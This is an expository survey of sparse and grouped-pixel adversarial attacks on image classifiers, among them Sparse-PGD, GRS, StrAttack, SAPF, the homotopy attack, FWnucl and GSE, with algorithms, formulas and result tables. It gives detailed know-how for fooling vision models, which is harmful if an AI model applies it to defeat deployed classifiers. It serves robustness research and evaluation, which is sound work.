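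| Network | σ-zero | Brendel and Bethge | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 11 | 16 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 15 | 17 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | 32 | 34 | 52 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| ImageNet, XCiT transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 23 | 31 | 58 |

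Changing at most five of an image's 150,528 values is therefore enough to fool the ordinary network on half of the ImageNet pictures. These medians include images that a network already misclassified, which count as zero changes. Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images, which helps explain why the robust ResNet-50 looks easier to fool than the ordinary network. On the ordinary network, σ-zero took 1.2 seconds per image and the Brendel and Bethge attack took almost four minutes.

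### SAIF and Sparse-PGD: separating where from how much

A sparse attack must choose which pixels to change and what colours to give them, and some attacks optimise the two separately. SAIF, which Tooba Imtiaz and colleagues first posted in 2022, writes the perturbation as a mask that selects pixels, multiplied by a set of colour changes. It limits the ℓ1 norm of the mask and the ℓ∞ norm of the changes. SAIF updates both with the Frank–Wolfe method, which at each step moves part of the way towards the best point of the permitted region. This keeps them inside the region, so the method needs no projection.

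Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, also separate the perturbation into a mask m and changes p, but the mask contains only zeros and ones, with at most k ones:

δ = p · m, pixel by pixel

The changes are easy to optimise because only the valid pixel range limits them. Sparse-PGD updates each one with a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, as in PGD under ℓ∞. It chooses the mask by keeping a continuous score for every pixel, adjusting the scores by gradient ascent and selecting the k pixels with the highest scores. If three pixels have scores of 2, 1 and 0.9 and k is 2, the mask is (1, 1, 0), and the third pixel enters only when its score overtakes one of the others. If the mask stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores.

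The colour chosen for a pixel outside the mask doesn't affect the image, so its gradient is zero. If the pixel later joins the mask, its colour has not been optimised. Sparse-PGD therefore has a second version, which updates the colours of all pixels as if each were in the mask. The first version is better at refining a given set of pixels, and the second is better at exploring new ones. Zhong and Liu's combined attack, Sparse-AutoAttack, runs both versions and then Sparse-RS, and counts an image as robust only if all three fail.

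They tested CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 20 pixels, or 2% of the image. The table gives the robust accuracy of an ordinary network and of the most robust network they tried for each kind of adversarial training. For Sparse-PGD it shows the better of the two versions.

| Trained against | Unaltered images | SparseFool | PGD0 | SAIF | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
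| Nothing | 93.9% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 84.6% | 54.5% | 21.4% | 42.7% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 91.8% | 64.2% | 25.5% | 57.3% | 15.8% | 18.8% | 14.1% |
| ℓ1 attacks | 80.7% | 65.4% | 39.8% | 55.6% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| PGD0 | 90.0% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 67.9% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD | 89.8% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 84.9% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

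Robustness under one norm transfers poorly to another. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks learns to ignore changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, but its training doesn't include pixels that change from black to white. Training against ℓ1 attacks helps somewhat more, probably because those perturbations are more concentrated. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) reports the opposite mismatch in some networks, which resist one-pixel attacks better than ordinary attacks.

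Weak attacks would also have made the networks look much more robust than they are. The ℓ∞ network's robust accuracy is 54.5% under SparseFool, at least eight times the true figure. This is partly because SparseFool does not aim for a fixed number of pixels, and cutting its perturbations down to 20 pixels makes them much less effective. The network trained on PGD0 examples withstands PGD0 fairly well but has almost no robustness to Sparse-RS.

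The last row shows a milder form of the same problem. Against the network trained on its attacks, Sparse-PGD fails on 81.7% of the images, while Sparse-RS fails on only 61.8%. The training has partly made the network's gradients misleading. Still, the network's robust accuracy of 61.7% is far above that of any other network in the table, and Sparse-PGD is fast enough to make such training practical. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a limit of 200 pixels, this training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 61.2%.

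### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

Duhme and colleagues asked whether a norm between the usual choices gives a better balance between sparse and smooth changes. For a given gradient w, the step that raises the loss most within an ℓp budget changes each value in proportion to

|wᵢ|^(1/(p − 1))

as long as no value reaches its limit. If one gradient entry is twice as large as another, its value changes twice as much under p = 2, four times as much under p = 1.5, ten times as much under p = 1.3 and about a thousand times as much under p = 1.1. The perturbation thus becomes steadily more concentrated as p falls towards 1.

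They attacked nine networks on four datasets with values of p from 1 to 2. To make the attacks comparable, they set each radius so that accuracy fell to a third of its usual level. They measured sparsity by how unevenly the change was distributed over the image, which gave tiny changes little weight even when there were many of them. They measured smoothness partly by how little blurring altered the perturbation. The best compromise between sparsity and smoothness was usually at p = 1.3 to 1.5, with convolutional networks near 1.3 and transformers somewhat higher.

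It is not very surprising that an intermediate p scored best. Duhme and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and chose the p whose lowest score was highest. As p increases, sparsity mostly falls and smoothness mostly rises, so each end of the range does badly on one of them. The specific range of 1.3 to 1.5 is more informative, but the attack algorithm also affects it. They used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and a Frank–Wolfe method for all other values, and sparsity jumped between p = 1 and p = 1.01. The paper is also inconsistent about which algorithm gives sparser perturbations.

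### Do ℓ1 attacks need large changes?

Shirian and colleagues kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and limited how much any single value could change. For example, with a budget of 20 and a limit of 4/255 per value, an attack must change at least 1,275 values to use its full budget. They tested ℓ1-APGD and two other ℓ1 attacks on six ordinary classifiers (18 combinations) and looked for the tightest limit that preserved at least 95% of each attack's original success rate.

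In all 18 cases, a limit of 32/255 or less was enough to keep at least 95% of the attack's success, the threshold used to select the limits. The median kept was 97%. The largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%, and the perturbation spread over nearly three times as many values. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD kept 95% of its success with a limit of 4/255, and the median LPIPS distance from the original picture fell by 68%. ℓ1 attacks on ordinary classifiers therefore tend to produce large, concentrated changes, but they can usually succeed without them.

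The attack has to apply the limit from the start. Shirian and colleagues also ran FMN without a limit on a CIFAR-10 network, then clipped the finished perturbations to 16/255. Only 3.8% still worked, compared with 91.9% when FMN applied the limit throughout and could compensate by changing other pixels.

Results were less consistent for robust networks. Against transformers trained with ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ1-APGD needed the full range of pixel values to keep its success rate on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This makes sense because their training made them resistant to small changes to every value. Against a network trained with ℓ1 attacks, ℓ1-APGD kept its success rate even when the change to each value was limited to 32/255.

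Some attacks succeeded more often with a limit. On an ImageNet transformer, the success rate of ℓ1-APGD rose from 63.5% without a limit to 78.8% with a limit of 32/255. Any perturbation within the limit was also allowed without it, so the unlimited search must have missed many adversarial examples.

### Gradients to propose changes, the loss to accept them

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing one more pixel at various points during attacks on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28, and on ImageNet it was close to zero or negative. This is consistent with DeepFool's success with linear approximations, because DeepFool changes each pixel much less.

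Other uses of the gradient were more reliable. Its sign shows whether to set each colour channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1. The resulting colour was the best of the eight possible combinations in 26% to 36% of cases on the robust CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 12.5% by chance. On ImageNet, the gradient was also much better for ranking pixels to remove than pixels to add.

The paper's attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses these findings to improve on Sparse-RS. At each step it does the following:

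1. Draw pixels to add at random, with a mild preference for those that the gradient ranks highly.
2. Draw the same number of pixels to remove, following the gradient's ranking more closely.
3. Set the colours of the new pixels according to the sign of the gradient.
4. Keep the swap only if the correct class's lead over the others really falls.
5. If the swap fails, do not propose the same pixels again until another swap succeeds.

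The fourth rule, keeping only improvements, matters most. In a simplified model from the paper, 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attack must select at least ten of them while changing no more than 20 pixels. An uninformed search that accepts every proposal would succeed about once in 70 million steps, but one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. In the experiments, the share of images still classified correctly was 9 to 29 percentage points higher when GRS accepted every proposal.

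The next table gives robust accuracy after 10,000 steps, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD column again shows the better of its two versions.

| Network | Pixels | GRS | Sparse-AutoAttack | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 20 | 3.1% | 5.2% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 18.8% |
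| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 20 | 6.4% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 58.0% | 61.3% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 50 | 26.4% | 28.4% | 30.5% | 40.3% | 37.2% |

GRS was significantly stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack in eight of 18 such tests and significantly weaker in one, on the ℓ2 network in the table. It also needs less than half of Sparse-AutoAttack's maximum computation. When GRS could change ten pixels, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept only 0.1% accuracy, so a good search can find pixels that fool the network in nearly every image, even with 3 × 10²³ possible sets to choose from.

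σ-zero does much worse here than in its own paper, where it beat PGD0, Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD in 17 of 18 comparisons with a fixed budget. The unit of measurement probably explains much of the difference. Cinà and colleagues counted colour values, so σ-zero gains nothing by changing all three values of the same pixel. Under a limit on pixels, the second and third values are free. They also gave the other attacks far fewer steps, which favours a method that converges quickly.

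*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the predicted label, whereas GRS needs the classifier's gradients and Sparse-RS needs at least its scores. The attack starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels and restores groups of pixel values from the original image, keeping each restoration that leaves the label wrong. Large groups save queries early on, but later the attack has to test smaller ones. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the size and order of the groups based on the results so far. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached a chosen label in 61% of cases while changing at most 1% of the values. SparseEvo, an earlier evolutionary method, succeeded in 25% of cases under the same limit.

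## 2018 to 2023: the first attacks on groups of neighbouring pixels

A sparse attack limits how many pixels change but not where they are, so the conspicuous pixels it produces are often scattered across the image. *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) gives the visibility of these pixels as a reason to group the changes together.

In *Structured Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) looked for a compromise between sparse attacks and those that alter nearly every pixel. They wanted to change only a few small regions of the image, without changing any pixel drastically. They also hoped that the position of these regions would help explain why the classifier fails. They used a penalty borrowed from statistics to make the regions compact.

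### The group lasso penalty

Statisticians use an ℓ1 penalty, known as the lasso, to select variables for a predictive model. The penalty sets many of the model's weights to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding variables. But some variables belong together, such as the yes-or-no variables that record which region a person lives in, and it makes little sense to keep two of them and drop the rest. In 2006 Ming Yuan and Yi Lin described the group lasso, which keeps or drops each group as a whole.

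For an image, each group is a patch of neighbouring pixels. Let δ_G be the part of the perturbation that falls in group G. The penalty is the sum of the ℓ2 lengths of all m groups:

g(δ) = ‖δ_G₁‖₂ + ‖δ_G₂‖₂ + … + ‖δ_Gₘ‖₂

Suppose an attacker has two groups of two values each, and changes one value by 0.3 and another by 0.4. If both values are in the same group, the group penalty is 0.5, the length of (0.3, 0.4). If they are in different groups, it is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ measures are the same in both cases, so only the group penalty is lower when the changes are in the same group.

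Whole groups fall to zero because the penalty does not square their lengths. If it did, shrinking a group's length from 0.01 to 0 would reduce the penalty by only 0.0001, so there would be little benefit in removing the group. Without squaring, the reduction is 0.01, the same as for shrinking a group from 0.50 to 0.49. Within a group that remains, the penalty does not favour changing only a few values, so all of them usually change.

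### How StrAttack works

Xu and colleagues' attack, StrAttack, forms its groups by sliding a square window across the image, moving it a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, each time. If the stride equals the window's width, the windows tile the image without overlapping, and if it is smaller, neighbouring windows share pixels. In their main experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used windows of 2 × 2 pixels with a stride of 2, which divides a CIFAR-10 image into 256 groups of 12 values. Their ImageNet classifier takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, and windows of 13 × 13 divide these into 529 groups of 507 values.

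The attack is targeted. For a wrong label t, it solves

minimise f(x + δ, t) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ · g(δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is Carlini and Wagner's logit margin multiplied by a constant, γ weights the perturbation's overall size, and τ weights the group penalty. Without the group penalty and the limit ε, this is Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack.

Gradient descent handles this problem badly. The length of a group has no gradient at zero, so ordinary steps tend to jump back and forth across zero instead of landing on it. StrAttack uses ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits a hard problem into easier ones. It keeps a main copy of the perturbation and three others, each responsible for one part of the problem, and gradually pulls them together. A constant ρ sets the strength of this pull. One iteration goes as follows:

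1. For the overall size, multiply every value by ρ/(ρ + 2γ), which is one third at the suggested settings.
2. For the limits, clip every value so that no change exceeds ε and all pixels stay between 0 and 1.
3. For the group penalty, shrink every group and set the shortest ones to zero.
4. Update the main copy with a gradient step on the classifier's loss, while also pulling it towards the other three copies.
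5. Record how far each of the three copies still differs from the main one, and add this difference to a running correction for the next iteration.

The first three steps start from the main copy, adjusted by the corrections, and each is solved with an exact formula. Only the fourth step uses the network, to compute a single gradient.

### The shrinking step

The third step is where groups disappear. Let v be a group's values before the step and θ = τ/ρ the threshold. The new values are

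(1 − θ/‖v‖₂) · v if ‖v‖₂ > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 0.2, the group (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5. The formula multiplies both values by 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, which gives (0.18, 0.24), with a length of 0.3. The group (0.1, 0.1) has a length of about 0.14, which is below the threshold, so both values become zero.

This is an example of a proximal step, which starts from a point v and finds the point y that minimises the penalty at y plus half the squared distance from v. For the first group, the penalty at (0.18, 0.24) is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and half the squared distance is 0.02, for a total of 0.08. Leaving the group unchanged would give a total of 0.10, and setting it to zero would give 0.125. Clipping is also a proximal step, for a penalty that is zero inside the permitted range and infinite outside it. Proximal steps are useful for penalties with sharp corners because they can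 set values to exactly zero.

At the suggested settings, τ = 2 and ρ = 1, the threshold is 2, although a typical CIFAR-10 perturbation has a total length of only about 0.35. A group can still pass the threshold because the running correction accumulates the difference each time the third step removes the group and the classifier's gradient restores it.

### Refinement on a fixed pattern

The group penalty also shrinks the groups it keeps. In the example, the surviving group lost 40% of its length, which weakens its effect on the classifier. StrAttack therefore has a second stage that uses the first only to decide which values may change. It fixes the smallest 3% of the non-zero changes at zero, along with everything that was already zero, then drops the group penalty and optimises the remaining values again. This worked for 73% of the perturbations. (The printed rule fixes a value at zero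 if its signed change is below the threshold, which would undo every change that darkens a pixel. Xu and colleagues presumably meant the absolute change.)

### StrAttack against Carlini and Wagner's attack

Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, with nine targets per image. The table shows the average case, in which both attacks always reached the target. It counts each colour channel separately.

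| Dataset and attack | Changed values | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner | 493 | 21.3 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| MNIST, StrAttack | 119 | 18.1 | 2.16 | 0.47 |
| MNIST, StrAttack with overlap | 157 | 16.2 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10, StrAttack | 487 | 7.1 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-10, StrAttack with overlap | 562 | 7.1 | 0.328 | 0.047 |
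| ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner | 263,140 | 198 | 0.68 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet, StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

On CIFAR-10, StrAttack changed about a sixth as many values, and its perturbation had nearly the same ℓ2 length. On ImageNet, it changed a fifth as many, but the perturbation was 56% longer in ℓ2 and its largest change was two and a half times as big. The paper's claim that StrAttack matches the distortion of earlier attacks is therefore too strong for ImageNet.

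StrAttack is also sparse only compared with attacks that change the whole image. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack changed about 13 pixels per image on CIFAR-10, or at most 39 colour values, though it changed each of them much more than StrAttack did.

Xu and colleagues tested whether Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 perturbations contained a sparse core by cutting them down to the same number of values as StrAttack's. Only 6.7% of the adversarial examples still worked, so the many tiny changes contribute to the attack even though each looks negligible. But the test is weak evidence of how sparse Carlini and Wagner's method could be, because it removed values from a finished perturbation that was only just large enough to work. Clipping FMN's finished ℓ1 perturbations had a similar effect.

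Overlapping windows gave less sparse perturbations. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that at least two groups control each pixel in an overlap. Each window has its own copy of the perturbation, and the main copy is the average of these, so a pixel that one window sets to zero can remain non-zero because of another. The window size may also have contributed, since the overlapping version used 3 × 3 windows instead of 2 × 2. Storing a copy for every window takes a lot of memory, since a CIFAR-10 image needs more than 200 copies.

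On CIFAR-10, the overlapping version produced perturbations with a smaller ℓ2 length than the Carlini and Wagner attack did. The Carlini and Wagner attack minimises ℓ2 length without a group penalty, so it must have failed to reach the best solution.

StrAttack was not much better than other attacks at getting past a strong defence. Against an MNIST network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, with changes of at most 0.3, it succeeded on 10% of images, the same as Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack, but changed 279 pixels instead of 723. Its examples transferred somewhat better between ImageNet networks. The target label was among the other network's top five in 25% to 28% of cases, compared with 15% to 25% for Carlini and Wagner's examples. StrAttack's longer perturbations may partly explain this advantage.

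### SAPF: choosing the values with a binary switch

StrAttack's user can make a perturbation sparser by raising τ, but can't ask for a particular number of changes. Fan, Wu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, removed this limitation in 2020. Their attack, SAPF, writes every change as a size δᵢ multiplied by a switch Gᵢ that is either 0 or 1, much as Sparse-PGD later did for whole pixels. It solves

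minimise ‖δ · G‖₂² + λ · L(x + δ · G, t) subject to Gᵢ ∈ {0, 1} and G₁ + … + Gₙ = k

where k is the exact number of values to change. Gradient methods can't handle a switch that is only on or off, so SAPF replaces this condition with two continuous ones. Every Gᵢ must lie between 0 and 1, and the squared distances of all n switches from ½ must add up to n/4. No switch in this range can contribute more than ¼, so the sum reaches n/4 only if every switch is at 0 or 1. With two switches, (0, 1) gives ¼ + ¼ = ½, as required, but (0.5, 1) gives only ¼.

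SAPF starts with every switch on, then improves the sizes and the switches in turn, holding one fixed while it improves the other. ADMM enforces the conditions on the switches. Each round takes 4,000 gradient steps, half on the sizes and half on the switches, and an attack can run for ten rounds at each of six values of λ, or up to 240,000 steps in all.

The basic version has no groups. To gather the changes together, Fan and colleagues divide the image into 350 superpixels, irregular patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and add the group lasso penalty to the switches, with each superpixel as a group. The length of a group of switches is the square root of the number that are on, and the penalty is the sum of these lengths. If 100 switches are on in the same group, the penalty is 10, but if they are in 100 different groups, it is 100. In their example pictures, this concentrates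 the changes on parts of the main object but makes the perturbation larger. They give no average results for the grouped version.

Without groups, SAPF's perturbations had smaller ℓ2 lengths than StrAttack's. On CIFAR-10, both changed about 540 values in the average case, with lengths of 0.44 for SAPF and 0.52 for StrAttack. On ImageNet, SAPF changed 56,218 values with a length of 0.72, and StrAttack changed 58,581 with a length of 0.97.

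The CIFAR-10 result is less convincing because Fan and colleagues may not have run the older attacks at their best settings. In the StrAttack paper's own tests, on a network of similar design and accuracy, the attack's perturbation changed 487 values and had a length of only 0.35, which would have beaten SAPF. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack changed 603 values in Fan and colleagues' comparison, a far worse result than in Carlini and Wagner's own tests.

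SAPF had a clearer advantage on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. It always reached its target and changed 563 values on average, whereas StrAttack succeeded in 52% of cases and changed 1,767. Adversarial training still made the attack harder, since SAPF needed perturbations nearly five times as long as on the ordinary network. Both attacks are slow. Fan and colleagues report that SAPF took 63 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 19 minutes per ImageNet image, while StrAttack took 80 seconds and 24 minutes.

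### The homotopy attack: counting active groups

The group lasso adds up the lengths of the groups, so it penalises large changes as well as additional groups. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, instead count the groups that contain any change at all:

minimise L(x + δ, t) + λ · (number of non-zero groups) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

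They set ε to 0.05, about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale, to keep the changes hard to see. If every value forms its own group, the method becomes an ordinary sparse attack.

The count also has a simple proximal step. Let s be the perturbation after a gradient step and p the same perturbation after clipping to the limits. A group keeps its clipped values if

‖s_G‖₂² − ‖s_G − p_G‖₂² > 2λ/L

and otherwise becomes zero. Here 1/L is the size of the gradient step. When no clipping is necessary, the rule just compares the group's squared length with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.04, the group (0.3, 0.4) has a squared length of 0.25 and stays exactly as it is, whereas the group lasso shrank it to (0.18, 0.24). The group (0.1, 0.1) has a squared length of 0.02 and becomes zero, as before.

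The difficulty is choosing λ, because a small change in it can suddenly add thousands of values to the perturbation. A homotopy method starts with a high λ and lowers it gradually, using each solution as the starting point for the next. The attack works as follows:

1. Find a λ close to the point where the first changes appear.
2. Run a series of proximal steps at this λ, and limit how many new values can become non-zero.
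3. Stop if the classifier outputs the target.
4. If the changes so far are well below ε on average, push them further with ordinary gradient steps, and temporarily allow fewer new ones.
5. Lower λ and return to the second step.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with StrAttack, SAPF and GreedyFool, a 2020 attack that adds values with large gradients and then removes those it doesn't need. StrAttack and SAPF have no built-in ε, so Zhu and colleagues tuned both to keep the largest change near 0.05. All the attacks in the table always succeeded. The times are per image.

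| Attack | CIFAR-10, values | ℓ2 | Time | ImageNet, values | ℓ2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrAttack | 546 | 0.50 | 143 s | 55,410 | 1.14 | 37 min |
| SAPF | 518 | 0.36 | 100 s | 54,743 | 0.98 | 26 min |
| GreedyFool | 289 | 0.61 | 0.4 s | 10,837 | 3.18 | 1.2 min |
| Homotopy, single values | 165 | 0.58 | 23 s | 2,706 | 2.13 | 8.6 min |
| Homotopy, groups | 502 | 0.88 | not reported | 7,711 | 3.46 | not reported |

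On ImageNet, the version without groups changed about 5% as many values as StrAttack, but its perturbations had nearly twice the ℓ2 norm. It changed the values it selected by 0.041 on average, close to the maximum of 0.05, while StrAttack's average was 0.0025. Much of the gain in sparsity therefore comes from making changes close to the maximum allowed.

Gradually lowering λ did not help by itself on ImageNet, but it did on CIFAR-10. Without the limit on new values and the extra push, the attack changed 16,343 values on ImageNet, more than the 13,582 changed by the same proximal method with a single λ found by binary search. On CIFAR-10, gradually lowering λ reduced the number of changed values from 283 to 223, and the two additions reduced it to 168.

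Sadiku and colleagues note that the grouped version uses superpixels from SLIC, a standard algorithm that clusters pixels by position and colour. On average, the attack needed to change 5.5 of 80 groups on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 of 423 on ImageNet. These figures make the perturbations look more compact than they are, at least on CIFAR-10, where the changed groups were 7% of the total but contained 16% of the image's values. The attack seems to favour large superpixels, presumably because the penalty for changing a group is the same whatever its size. The count also depends on where the boundaries fall. For example, changing a small sensitive area where four superpixels meet counts as changing four groups.

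The running times depend heavily on the implementation and network. Sadiku and colleagues later tested the grouped homotopy attack on another CIFAR-10 network, where it took more than 12 minutes per targeted image.

### FWnucl: smooth changes inside a group

The penalties so far control which groups change, but they don't distinguish smooth shading from random speckle inside a group. *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2022) used the nuclear norm, which does distinguish them. The paper treats one colour channel of the perturbation as a matrix. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers. The nuclear norm adds up the strengths of these patterns, which are called the matrix's singular values.

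If every pixel in a 2 × 2 patch changes by 0.1, one pattern describes the change. The singular values are 0.2 and 0, so the nuclear norm is 0.2. If one of the four changes is −0.1 instead, the patch needs two patterns, with singular values of 0.14 each, and the nuclear norm is 0.28. The ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ measures are the same for both patches.

The nuclear norm favours perturbations made from few patterns, called low-rank perturbations, just as an ℓ1 penalty favours few non-zero entries. Low-rank perturbations tend to vary in broad bands instead of from pixel to pixel. Kazemi and colleagues describe the effect of these perturbations as a slight blur, although the attack adds values to the image rather than applying a blurring filter.

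To limit the changes to certain regions, the attack, FWnucl, uses a nuclear group norm. This has the same form as the group lasso, but measures each group by its nuclear norm instead of its ℓ2 length:

w₁‖δ_G₁‖\* + w₂‖δ_G₂‖\* + … + wₘ‖δ_Gₘ‖\* ≤ r

where ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm and r is the budget. The weights make changes more expensive in some groups than in others. An attacker can give smooth areas such as sky a high weight, since changes are easiest to see there.

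FWnucl is a fixed-budget attack that uses the Frank–Wolfe method, like SAIF. At each step, it moves towards a perturbation made of a single pattern in a single group of pixels, so after 20 steps it has changed at most 20 groups. Each step computes only the strongest pattern in the gradient, which is much faster than computing the full set that a projection would require.

The paper's formula for choosing the group appears to contain a mistake. With equal weights, it selects the group whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), but the best choice is the group whose gradient has the largest singular value. Suppose one group's gradient has singular values of 3 and 0, and another's has 2 and 2. The formula selects the second group because its sum is 4 rather than 3. But a step can use only one pattern, so the first group would give a larger gain.

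### How well FWnucl works

Nuclear-norm attacks without groups were effective against networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, an attack with a nuclear-norm budget of 3 reduced accuracy from 66.7% on unaltered images to 24.9%. AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 25.2%, but the ℓ2 norm of its perturbations was more than three times as large (11.8 against 3.6). Sparse attacks had already shown a similar weakness in such networks.

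The next table shows the effect of grouping pixels. Kazemi and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 1,024 pixels, on a network trained against ℓ2 attacks. The network labelled 90% of the images correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy | Changed pixels | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm, budget 1 | 32.6% | 1,023 | 1.64 |
| Nuclear group norm, budget 1 | 74.5% | 148 | 0.82 |
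| Nuclear group norm, budget 3 | 34.6% | 225 | 2.02 |
| Nuclear group norm, budget 5 | 17.6% | 297 | 2.70 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 radius 1 | 33.7% | 1,022 | 1.00 |

With a budget of 3, the grouped attack lowered accuracy about as much as AutoAttack while changing 22% of the pixels, but its perturbation had twice the ℓ2 norm. Grouping therefore made the perturbation larger here, unlike in StrAttack's CIFAR-10 results.

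Kazemi and colleagues also report that FWnucl clearly beats StrAttack on this network, which kept 57.8% accuracy under StrAttack. That comparison is not reliable, because the StrAttack perturbations have an average largest change of 2.05 and an ℓ2 length of 44.9, while no pixel value can change by more than 1 on the scale used for the other attacks. Either the scale was different or the attack didn't run properly. StrAttack also changed nearly every pixel in this test, although it is designed to leave most of them unchanged.

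FWnucl needs few steps. Kazemi and colleagues used 20 on CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet for the version without groups, though they give no running times. With a fixed budget, the attack can fail. When Sadiku and colleagues later tested the grouped version with a budget of 5, it fooled an ordinary ImageNet network on only 47% of images. The perturbations are also specific to the network they target. When Kazemi and colleagues made adversarial examples for each of three ImageNet networks and tested them on the other two, only 12% to 18% transferred.

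Training on FWnucl examples gave a CIFAR-10 network some protection against the attack. With a nuclear budget of 1.5, the network kept 28.2% accuracy, compared with 19.1% for one trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 11.5% for one trained against ℓ2 attacks. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, however, the network trained on FWnucl examples kept 50.1%, compared with 65.1% for the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

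## 2023 to 2026: group attacks that choose their own regions

StrAttack, FWnucl, the homotopy attack and the grouped version of SAPF all start from a fixed set of windows or superpixels, so their penalties depend partly on where the group boundaries fall. GSE, which Sadiku and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, instead starts from a few changed pixels and grows regions around them.

### How GSE grows a region

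GSE first chooses which pixels to change, and then works out how much to change them. While choosing, it penalises the sum of the square roots of the changes:

√|δ₁| + √|δ₂| + … + √|δₙ|

This is the sum inside the ℓp formula with p = ½. For p below 1, the formula gives only a quasinorm, because the size of a sum can exceed the sum of the sizes. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but their sum, (1, 1), has size 4. The square root penalizes many small changes more than one large change with the same ℓ1 length. One change of 0.25 adds 0.5 to the sum, while 25 changes of 0.01 add 2.5.

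After each gradient step, GSE applies the proximal step for this penalty, as StrAttack does for the group lasso. If λ is the weight of the penalty and the step size is 1, the proximal step sets every change to zero that is no larger than

(∛54 / 4) · (2λ)^(2/3)

With λ = 0.01, the cut-off is about 0.070. A change of 0.06 becomes zero, a change of 0.08 shrinks to 0.060, and a change of 0.5 shrinks only slightly, to 0.493.

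The regions grow because every pixel has its own λ, which GSE updates after each iteration:

1. Mark every changed pixel with a 1 and every other pixel with a 0.
2. Blur this map, so that each pixel near a changed one gets a value M between 0 and 1.
3. Where M is above zero, divide λ by 1 + M.
4. Everywhere else, divide λ by a constant q of at most 1, which raises it if q is below 1.

In the middle of a changed area, M is 1 and λ halves. If λ falls from 0.01 to 0.005, the cut-off drops from 0.070 to 0.044, so a change of 0.06 is no longer set to zero but only shrunk to 0.049. Far from any changed pixel, λ rises. Sadiku and colleagues set q to 0.25 on CIFAR-10, which quadruples λ at every iteration, and the first such increase raises the cut-off from 0.070 to 0.175. On ImageNet they set q to 0.9, so λ grows more slowly.

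The first phase lasts 30 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. GSE then selects the pixels whose λ is below its starting value and drops the square-root penalty. For the rest of its 200 iterations, it solves

minimise L(x + δ, t) + μ‖δ‖₂

over the selected pixels only, using a form of gradient descent with momentum. Since the selection depends on λ and not on the changes themselves, this phase can also change pixels that the first phase left alone.

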